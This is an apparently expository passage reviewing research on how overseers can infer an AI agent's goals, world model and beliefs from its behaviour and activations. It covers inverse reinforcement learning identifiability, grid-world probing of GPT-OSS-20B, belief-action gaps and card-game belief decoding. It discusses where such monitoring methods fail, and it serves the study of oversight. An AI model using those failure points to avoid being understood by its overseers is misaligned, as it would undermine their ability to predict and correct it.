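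That ambiguity is harmless for plan prediction, because an overseer can use either of two descriptions that imply the same action everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and so can already predict every action. The ambiguity can cause harm when someone separates the inferred goal from its planner. If a developer gave the second row's goal to a competent maximiser, the new system would try to keep patients ill. The third row is more of a problem for prediction. An overseer who has seen only the first situation cannot tell this assistant from the others, but this assistant will act differently in the second.

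Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour isn't enough to identify the right one. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes one pair turns it into a program for the opposite pair, so the two are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward and just outputs the observed policy, are simpler than any reasonable one. This second argument is less secure because, unlike the first, it relies on the conjecture that a reasonable account of human biases is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, and their support for that conjecture is mostly qualitative.

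### Three ways to narrow down the goal

An overseer can observe the agent in more than one environment, which would expose the assistant that always gives treatment 1. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead to outcomes can reconstruct the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, with few experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing several experts who share a reward also determines it up to a constant, and a case with outside variables in which this fails. But all of these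 results assume a known planner, such as one that chooses optimally or one that picks better actions more often in a specified way. The first two assistants in the table act the same way in every environment, so observing them in more environments can't distinguish them.

The overseer can rule out the second assistant by assuming that agents try to get more of their reward, not less. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because observation alone cannot supply it, and they suggest that people rely on similar shared assumptions when they judge each other's motives. The methods described earlier that infer a goal and a computing limit together also make an assumption about the planner, since they restrict which planners the agent might have. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates how much ambiguity remains under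 several popular assumptions and how wrong each can be before the inference fails. It concludes that neither the ambiguity nor the errors in the assumptions will ever disappear entirely, except possibly in very narrow domains.

The third option is internal evidence, which overseers can get from neural networks but mostly can't get from people. If an overseer finds a component that scores outcomes, and editing those scores changes the choice of treatment, the assistant is not giving treatment 1 out of habit. The scores alone don't show what the assistant is trying to bring about, because they could be rewards to maximise or penalties to minimise. The overseer would also have to find out whether the component that makes the choice selects high scores or low ones.

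### Recovering a transition model from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead infer the model from the policy and the goals. They prove that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its actions change the environment, and that an observer can extract this transition model from the agent's choices without access to its activations.

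Their algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals and observes which half it pursues. A simplified example uses the robot that may fall on its short cut. The observer tells it to make ten attempts and offers two ways to succeed: press a green button and then fall at most *k* times, or press a red button and then fall more than *k* times. If the chance of a fall is 0.2, a competent robot presses red when *k* is 1, because the probability of more than one fall is 0.62. It presses green when *k* is 2, because the probability of at most two falls is 0.68. The switch at two falls in ten gives an estimate of 0.2. If the chance of a fall were 0.1, the robot would switch at *k* = 1.

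The theorem limits the error of the recovered probabilities:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

*P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a row for which the agent's competence holds. The failure rate *δ* limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so an agent with *δ* = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often. With this failure rate and *P* = 0.2, the error is at most 0.19 when *n* = 11 and at most 0.06 when *n* = 101. An agent that can carry out longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. A second theorem shows that the choices of agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action contain no information about the transition probabilities.

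Richens and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe in full and whose rules stay the same.

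The method has two drawbacks for an overseer. First, it assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment, and it recovers the real transition probabilities rather than the agent's own model of them. To recover that model, including its mistakes, the overseer must instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to it. Second, the overseer must set the agent's goals. An agent that pursued its own goal instead would not meet the theorem's conditions, so the algorithm cannot uncover a hidden goal.

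It also would not be enough to predict what the medical assistant will do. Models A and B give the same probability to every combination of blood pressure and recovery after each treatment. If the treatments were the only actions, the algorithm would recover only those probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can master new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other, but needs this knowledge to cope when the environment changes. An overseer could distinguish the two models by observing the assistant's choices in cases where a drug had set the blood pressure, but the record contains no such cases.

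## A language model in a grid world: does its decoded map explain its moves?

The overseer of the medical assistant had only a record of its behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues also had their agent's activations, the true world state at every step, and a goal stated in the agent's instructions. They could decode the agent's map, work out the best moves on that map, and check whether the agent made them.

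### The agent and its task

The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI trained to reason in writing before it answers. It moves through a square grid of 7 to 15 cells a side, shown as text with one symbol per cell: "#" for a wall, "_" for open floor, "A" for the agent and "G" for the goal. The model's instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step it reasons, outputs a direction (up, down, left or right), and then receives a new prompt with the updated grid. The new prompt contains no record of earlier moves, so the model chooses each move from scratch.

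The researchers first tried hiding parts of the grid in fog, but the model walked into walls and towards dead ends that it had already seen, so they showed it the whole grid. Any false belief the model has about the layout is therefore about something in its prompt.

The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, from empty rooms to mazes with no loops, and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They used A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to find the optimal moves. On average, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal, ranging from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. The model ran at its "low" reasoning setting because otherwise it would not finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Some of its errors may therefore come from a shallow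 search rather than a bad map.

### What the probes recovered

To decode the map, the researchers recorded the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the reasoning begins. The probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classifies the cell as wall, open floor, agent, goal, or the padding around smaller grids. Repeating this for every cell produces a whole map.

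A nonlinear probe classified 69% to 75% of the cells correctly, depending on grid size, while a linear probe reached at most 39%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the grid nonlinearly. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe only adds a contribution from the activations to one from the cell's coordinates. The activations therefore shift its scores by the same amount for every cell, so the probe can hardly single out the agent's cell, however the network represents it. The Othello researchers avoided this problem by fitting a separate probe for each square.

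Overall accuracy also makes the map look better than it is. The grids shown in the paper have a solid outer wall, which fills 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid, and a nonlinear probe can learn where that wall is without any other information about the layout.

The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative, since they change from grid to grid. The probe labelled the agent's true cell correctly 72% to 100% of the time and the goal's 83% to 99% of the time, but it gave the same labels to many nearby cells. Arghal and colleagues reported on their conference poster that, on the largest grids, only 7% of the cells labelled "goal" contained the goal. That works out at about twelve "goal" cells per grid. The cell the probe rated most likely to contain the agent was correct 83% of the time on 7×7 grids and 27% to 45% of the time on larger ones. For the goal, the figure fell from 80%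 on the smallest grids to 20% on the largest. Even on 15×15 grids, these top-rated cells were on average less than two steps from the correct ones.

The researchers also probed the activations at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. On 11×11 grids, overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, and accuracy in locating the agent's cell fell from 85% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the activations shift from describing the grid to selecting the next move. In support of this, a separate probe for the number of steps to the goal became slightly more accurate, as its average error fell from 3.2 steps to 2.7. The agent still has access to the layout after reasoning, because the text of the grid remains in its context.

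### Comparing moves with two maps

The central comparison uses the map from before the reasoning. For each step of a run, the researchers placed the agent and the goal at their most probable cells on the decoded map. They computed every optimal first move on that map and checked whether the agent's actual move was among them. They repeated this check with the true grid.

Suppose the goal is six cells to the right of the agent, in the same row of an empty room. The only optimal move is right. If the probe places the goal one row too high, up and right are both optimal on the decoded map. An agent that goes up has then made a mistake on the true grid, even though its move is optimal on the decoded map.

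On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The table gives some of the results behind these averages.

| Grids | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on decoded map | Truly suboptimal moves that are optimal on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
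| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Empty rooms | 100% | 94.6% | no such moves |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the agent's failures can be attributed to an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the world rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. But the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because almost any wrong map would make some bad moves look good. When the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map with the goal in a random direction would make a given move look optimal about half the time. If there is only one route, it would do so about a quarter of the time. The figures in the last column are higher than these rough chance rates, which suggests that the decoded maps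 contain some information about the agent's errors, but the paper doesn't report a baseline. One could be obtained by shifting the decoded positions by the same distance in random directions and counting again. If fewer bad moves then looked good, the probe's errors would have to be in the same direction as the agent's.

In mazes, nearly two-thirds of the bad moves were also bad on the decoded map. Finding a route takes the most search in mazes, so an agent with an accurate map but a limited search procedure might make these mistakes.

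The decoded map predicted the agent's moves less accurately than the grid in the prompt, which an overseer can read without a probe. Predicting that the agent would make an optimal move on the true grid was right for about 87% of moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map. The decoded map is more accurate only when the agent is about to make a mistake, and the overseer doesn't know in advance when that will be.

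### A blurred agent or a blurred probe

If the agent planned on the blurred map that the probe recovers, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid. In empty rooms, all of its moves were optimal on the true grid, but 5.4% of them looked like mistakes on the decoded map. For those moves, the probe misplaced something that the agent had evidently located well enough to act on.

At other grid sizes too, most moves that looked suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid. The share was 86.6% on 7×7 grids and 61.1% on 15×15 grids. Combining these percentages with those in the table shows that, out of 100 moves on the largest grids, about 66 were optimal on both maps, 13 only on the true grid, 13 only on the decoded map, and 8 on neither. On the smallest grids, 8 or 9 were optimal only on the true grid and about 1 only on the decoded map. The probe's map is therefore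 clearly less accurate than the model's own on small grids, while on large grids the moves don't favour either the true grid or the decoded map.

Part of the blur in the decoded map comes from how the researchers trained the probe. Each grid has one agent and one goal but dozens of walls and open cells, so they repeated the rare examples until all classes were equally common. A probe trained on such data will label far too many cells "agent" or "goal". This explains many of the extra labels, but it is a weaker explanation for errors in the single most probable cell.

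The network may also have no complete map at the three tokens where the probe looks for one. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and then exchanged parts of the activations between prompts. The answers showed that the models mostly stored each stated relation as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it. They relied much less on placing everyone in one coordinate system. The tasks involved family trees, age comparisons and similar relations, not grids. But if a model handles a grid in the same way, it can work out where the goal is when it needs to, and a probe at the end of the prompt will find only a rough summary.

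Asking the model directly about nearby walls gave more accurate results than probing its activations. Okcu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B which of the cells next to the agent were walls, in 15 situations from a similar grid, and it was right every time. Probes of its activations during the original decisions were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. But the questions required a separate run of the model, so the answers may include information that it didn't use when it chose its move.

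Evidence also suggests that language models read text grids poorly, which would blur the agent's own map. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the same kind of maze in two formats. It solved 80% to 86% of mazes between 5×5 and 7×7 when given a list of which cells connect, but only 16% to 34% when given a grid of symbols. Gemini had to write out a whole route rather than just the next move, so these figures don't apply directly to GPT-OSS-20B. They still make it plausible that some of GPT-OSS-20B's errors on large grids begin with a misread layout.

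### Allowing more candidate positions

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map fits the moves less well than the true grid because their method reduced several probable positions to one. They repeated the comparison with the 3, 5 or 10 most probable cells for the agent and for the goal, and checked each move against the whole set. The moves then generally fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid, except in empty rooms, where every move was already optimal on the true grid. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agent plans under uncertainty about where things are.

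But a larger set of candidates makes agreement easier whether or not the agent is uncertain. Three candidate cells for the agent and three for the goal give up to nine combinations, and ten of each give up to a hundred. If a move has to be optimal for only one combination, adding candidates can never lower the score. In an open room with goal candidates on both the left and right of the agent, a step in either direction counts as optimal. The true grid had only one position for each, so the comparison was uneven.

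The formula for *a*\* given earlier would provide a stricter test, because it averages over all the possible positions, so a move that suits only one of them wouldn't necessarily pass. The formula usually gives one or two moves, however many candidates there are, so the decoded probabilities could fail the test. The comparison would also be fairer if the true grid had the same leeway, with a few cells allowed around each real position.

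### Copying activations between runs

None of these comparisons shows that the agent uses the decoded map. The researchers tested for a causal link with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They prepared pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal on both grids in a pair, and the agent chose well on each. If the copied activations contained the belief that the agent acts on, the agent's move should have changed to suit the other grid.

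Copying one layer at a time didn't change the move in any of 456 runs, which covered the tokens of the whole grid, the tokens of the altered cells alone, and the places before and after the reasoning where the probes read the map. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but the paper's main text limits this effect to the grid's tokens and the token just before the answer. The move stayed the same in 144 control runs where it should have, so the copying did not simply disrupt the model.

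The single-layer failures don't prove that the agent ignores the map, because later layers can use the unedited text of the grid and undo the change. The successes don't prove that it uses the map either, because copying all layers at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and copying all layers just before the answer is close to copying the answer itself. The board edits in Othello-GPT changed a single disc, but no edit here changed only the decoded position of the goal. The link between this map and the agent's moves is therefore still a correlation.

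### Decoding ten moves at once

The researchers also tried to predict the agent's future moves without first decoding a map. They trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs to predict the first ten moves from the activations at three tokens, recorded either before or after the reasoning that led to the first move. They tested it on 300 other runs.

This plan decoder outputs all ten moves at once, so it can't base later moves on its own earlier outputs. A decoder that produced them one by one could predict another "right" after "right, right", since routes often run straight, and the result would look like a plan even if the activations held only the first step. The researchers also compared decoders of different sizes, because a decoder that was solving the maze by itself should improve as it grows. The four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one.

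The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded before it. Accuracy drops quickly over longer sequences, because a prediction counts only if every move up to that point is correct. The best results were 7.3% for five moves and 3.8% for seven. Both came from activations recorded before the reasoning, which do better from the fifth move on.

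Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a low standard for routes with straight stretches. A decoder that recovered only the general direction of the goal could do far better than chance by repeating that direction in several of its ten outputs. The results from before the reasoning fit this explanation. The first move was right 41.5% of the time, but when it was, the next four were right about 65% of the time on average, as one would expect if one piece of information determined several moves.

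It is also unclear whether the decoder reads a plan. The agent chooses each move from a new prompt, so every move after the first in the training data comes from a later decision. The activations could help predict those moves because they represent a route, or only because they represent the grid on which the agent will choose them.

The 66.5% accuracy is of limited use to an overseer because it is measured just before the model answers. By then the model usually gives one move nearly all the probability, so the overseer could let it finish answering and check the move before it is carried out. The decoder is still wrong a third of the time, which further suggests that these three tokens hold only part of the information the agent uses.

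### A key that opens nothing

In a different set of grids, a key influenced the agent's moves even when it had no use, and no map would show that influence. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch the key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key.

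In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key, but a slightly larger share of its moves were optimal.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training data, and that the instruction to take the shortest route doesn't fully suppress this association. The prompt may also contribute, because the one they print for these grids describes keys and doors at length and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

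The agent's pull towards the key isn't a mistake about the layout. A perfect map would show the key in the same cell whether or not the agent was drawn to it, so an overseer who computed the shortest route on that map would fail to predict the detour. The pull enters the formula for *a*\* either through *V*, the value of arriving in each state, or through a search procedure that favours moves towards keys. We can't tell which from the detours alone. Okcu and colleagues later added an estimate of the agent's preferences to the same model and setup.

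## Key-and-door grids and card games: right beliefs, wrong actions

A bad move can come from a wrong belief or from a failure to act on a correct one. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes, using a grid similar to Arghal and colleagues' and the same language model. They decoded the agent's belief about its situation and inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible situation. They then compared every move with the best move given that belief and those values.

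### Dividing up the loss from a bad move

Every move in the grid has a certain result, which simplifies the formula for *a*\*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and let *b*(*s*) be the decoded probability that the agent is in *s*. The expected regret of an action is the value the agent loses by taking it, compared with the best action in each possible state, averaged over those states:

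$$\Delta = \sum_{s} b(s)\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

This loss is the sum of two parts, Δ = *R* + *I*:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s,a') \;-\; \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

$$I = \sum_{s} b(s)\max_{a'} Q(s,a') \;-\; \max_{a'} \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s,a')$$

*R* is the belief-action gap, the value an agent loses by not taking the action its decoded belief favours. *I* is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before it acts. *I* is the same whichever action the agent takes.

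Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to being in one cell and 0.4 to being in another. Going up is worth 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and the reverse is true of going right. Going up then has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.4, while an agent that knew its cell could always get 1. If the agent goes right, *R* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, *I* = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the expected regret is 0.6. If it goes up, *R* is 0, but the expected regret is still 0.4 because the agent may be in the second cell.

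If *R* is zero, an overseer with the same belief and values could have predicted the action, unless several actions tied for best. A large *I* means the decoded belief is too vague to show which action is really best.

### The gap before and after reasoning

The agent made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs on a single 9×9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, and the researchers combined their outputs into probabilities for 142 possible states. They inferred each state's value with a one-step form of inverse reinforcement learning. This method computes the value from the activations typical of that state, with weights chosen so that the agent's moves tend to lead to higher-valued states.

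The researchers fitted the probes and values twice, once to activations at the end of the prompt and once to those at the end of the reasoning. To get a move for the end of the prompt, they made the model answer without reasoning.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
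| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Position decoded exactly, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Moves predicted from the inferred values, in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

The belief-action gap shrank by more than 40% while the decoded belief became more blurred. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs sharper. They suggest that some failures come from how the agent turns information into action rather than from a lack of information.

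### What a weak preference model does to the gap

The inferred values predict too few of the agent's moves for *R* to be a reliable measure of this failure. With four directions, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and before reasoning the values barely improve on that. If the values are not the agent's own, *R* counts a loss whenever the agent follows its actual preferences. For example, if the agent is drawn to keys, as in the experiments with useless keys, but the fitted values don't reflect this, a step towards the key adds to *R* even though the agent's belief and preferences favour it.

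*R* can also be too small. If an agent with a poor search procedure keeps walking into the same dead end, the fitting procedure will assign that dead end a high value, and the agent's mistakes will look like preferences.

The researchers fitted the values from before and after reasoning separately, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be in the same units. Doubling every value in one set would double its *R* without changing which action is best. The gap shrank when they repeated the analysis with other settings for how strongly values affect choices, and these repeated analyses don't put the two sets on a common scale.

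A blurred belief can also reduce *R* by itself. In the two-cell example, an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.2. If the belief were 0.9 and 0.1, the same move would have a gap of 0.8, because a sharp belief favours one action more strongly. The decoded belief became more blurred after reasoning, so part of the fall in *R* may have come from the probe. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct at both points, but the belief became more blurred there too. The researchers know the agent's true position at every step, so they could rule out this effect by calculating both gaps from that position and a single set of values.

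A control in a separate experiment, on a grid with four rooms, makes a real gap more plausible. When the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the moves on the shortest path instead of the agent's own moves, its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves correctly, but the agent's moves don't follow any ranking this simple. The agent may fail to use the information, or it may have preferences that a one-step model cannot express.

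For plan prediction, 45.2% is a poor result. Predicting moves by assuming that the agent is competent worked far better in Arghal and colleagues' grids, although this method often allows more than one move.

### When the agent settles on a move

An overseer can also follow the agent's preference while it reasons. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose a direction immediately. The commitment point is the earliest of these points after which the choice stays the same. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half of the text came after the model had settled. Before that, its preference changed six times on average.

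The model also committed to a move well before writing it down. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence announcing the final move, the forced answers had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. An overseer who interrupts the model can therefore often learn its move earlier than someone who only reads the reasoning. But a commitment point can only be identified in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would change again before the end.

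In the grid, the preference strengthened gradually. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a more abrupt change in mathematics, science and logic problems. They made three models answer after each sentence of their reasoning and looked for the largest jump in confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. GPT-OSS-20B's largest jump came 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the dataset, compared with 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

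The text before the jump also affected the answer more than the text after it. GPT-OSS-20B's answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. Some of the contrast with the grid may come from the method, since Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

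Task difficulty also affects how early a probe can predict a model's answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two larger models from their activations. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes were often right from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose as the models reasoned.

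### Correct answers about the grid and bad moves

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the agent in the grid settled on a move by correcting a mistaken belief. If it did, its answers to questions about the grid should improve around the commitment point. In 46 decisions, they asked the model after each sentence of its reasoning whether there was a wall on each side of the agent, whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open. The model's answers were right 82.8% of the time before the commitment point and 83.0% after it.

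The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases. The preference changed from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these cases. However, none of the six questions was about the route, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still make a bad move because of a false belief, such as a wrong count of the steps to the key.

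The model's answers about the grid still helped somewhat with prediction. The researchers tried to predict whether the model would abandon an optimal move within the next three sentences, using its confidence, its recent changes of preference and its progress through the reasoning. These predictions scored 0.273, compared with 0.066 for random ranking. Adding the model's answers raised the score to 0.334.

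The clearest examples of a right belief with a wrong action are three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When asked, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. These are only three cases, from a small set that the researchers put together mainly to study failures. The model gave its answers about the walls in separate runs from those in which it chose its moves.

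### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To find out what controls the move, the researchers first combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning text from another, in which the agent had chosen a different direction. The model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move originally chosen for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

The researchers could change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence, which stated that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. This always switched its preference to the suggested move when its probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

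Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe measured fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

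The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The added sentence named a move, so its effect shows that the model follows suggestions in its own reasoning, not that it acts on its beliefs about the grid. Later layers could undo the activation edits by using the unedited text, as in Arghal and colleagues' patching experiment. The probe at those tokens also measured how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. Activation edits can work for simpler choices. According to *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), linear probes can detect whether a model is about to call a tool, and edits along the directions such probes find can reverse that decision.

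### Beliefs about an opponent

The belief-action gap in the grid depends on values that the researchers had to infer. In a game with stated payoffs, an overseer already knows what each outcome is worth. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three such games, in each of which the players have to infer something hidden:

- In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive points from a table in the prompt. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.
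- In a variant of Kuhn poker, a simple betting game, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet over three rounds. The opponents' cards are hidden.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who was bluffing. The hidden facts are the bluffer's identity and, for the bluffer, the word.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and compared the probes' readings with the model's answers to questions about the same hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word, which the researchers read with a cruder method, comparing the activations with the model's representations of the candidate words.

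An overseer may therefore learn more from a model's activations than from its stated beliefs. But the decoded beliefs were flawed too, because the models responded too weakly to new evidence about their opponents as a game went on.

### How much better the models could have played

In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the decoded belief, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff if that belief is right. Suppose A scores 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B scores 4 and 6. If the decoded belief is that the opponent will play A with a probability of 0.7, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 for A and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 for B, so A is the best response.

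The best response to the decoded belief had a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure includes small gains, because the researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the two actions. A model that gave the better action a probability of 0.9 would still have scored slightly below the best response. The size of the gap is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have achieved nearly all of the rest.

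In many of the games, the models could choose the better action without any belief about the opponent, so these figures don't show that they failed to use their beliefs. In the example printed in the paper, B yields 9.6 against A and 7.9 against B, while A yields 4.2 and 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random from a uniform distribution, which should make one action better in this way in about half of all games. If best responses yielded more in 95% of all games, they must have done so in roughly nine out of ten of that half. Even a false belief leads to the right action in those games, so the models' failure there was in comparing the payoffs.

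### The letter A, and beliefs written into the prompt

Part of the models' poor play came from the names of the actions. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was called A. When it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely between games, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. Llama still favoured the letter A when the researchers listed B first in the prompt. An overseer who knew about this bias could predict the model's moves better than one who knew only its beliefs and the payoffs.

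Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the bias towards A, but it didn't reliably earn them more points in any of the games. The researchers don't establish why, but the loss in the matrix games suggests an explanation. A model told that its opponent will probably play A still has to multiply the payoffs by the probabilities and compare the results. The prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the model couldn't write out the calculation. The added belief is irrelevant when one action is better whatever the opponent does.

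Changing the beliefs inside the network had a weaker effect. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations to make the model represent, for example, an opponent who plays A more often. They then checked whether its choices moved towards those it made against such an opponent. This happened in around 70% of matrix games, where chance would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B in the poker game, it was about 50%.

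Newer models have a smaller gap between beliefs and actions. GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not available, would have earned more by responding optimally to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly had no bias towards a particular letter.

### Whether the probe found a belief at all

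A critic can object that these probes read information the model has but doesn't use, and that the model chooses its move from some other representation of the game. The weak effect of editing the probe's direction would then show only that the researchers edited the wrong representation.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of an internal belief, the estimate a linear probe can read just before the model acts, doesn't require the model to use that estimate. If the model's choice depends on a different, less accurate representation, the model has failed to use accurate information, which is what they mean by a belief-action gap. They add that most parts of a network begin by applying a linear function to the activations, so the next step can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. Their payoff comparison also involves no edits, and it gives the same result for the beliefs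 the models stated in words.

This reply supports the claim that the models could have played better with the information they had, but it doesn't help with plan prediction. To predict a move, an overseer needs the representation the model acts on, which may not be the most accurate estimate in its activations. Information can also be available to later layers that have not learned to use it, as with the directions that Emneby and colleagues' first probe used.

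The objection is strongest for the belief behind the 95% figure. To check that the models had done the inference, the researchers trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It could not predict the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, but the probes could, so the network must have computed something about them. For the opponent's probabilities of playing A and B, however, the predictor did nearly as well as the probe. Those probabilities are close to a count of the opponent's past moves, which a probe could compute even if the activations only recorded the moves.

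In another experiment, the models played well even when their beliefs were hard to decode. In one version of the matrix games, they had to work out which of two possible payoff tables applied. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in this version, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen moves directly from the history and the payoffs, without representing the type. An overseer who relied on the decoded type would have expected much worse play.

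### Knowledge that the model writes down

If the model writes out both what it knows and which action follows from it, neither the probe nor the inferred values are a problem. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with Gemma 2 27B. The model had 50 turns to press coloured buttons that gave random rewards with different averages. The researchers told it to use UCB, a standard method that scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model had to calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one.

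The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. An overseer who expected the model to follow its calculations would usually have been wrong, and would have done better to predict that it would choose a button it had already tried.

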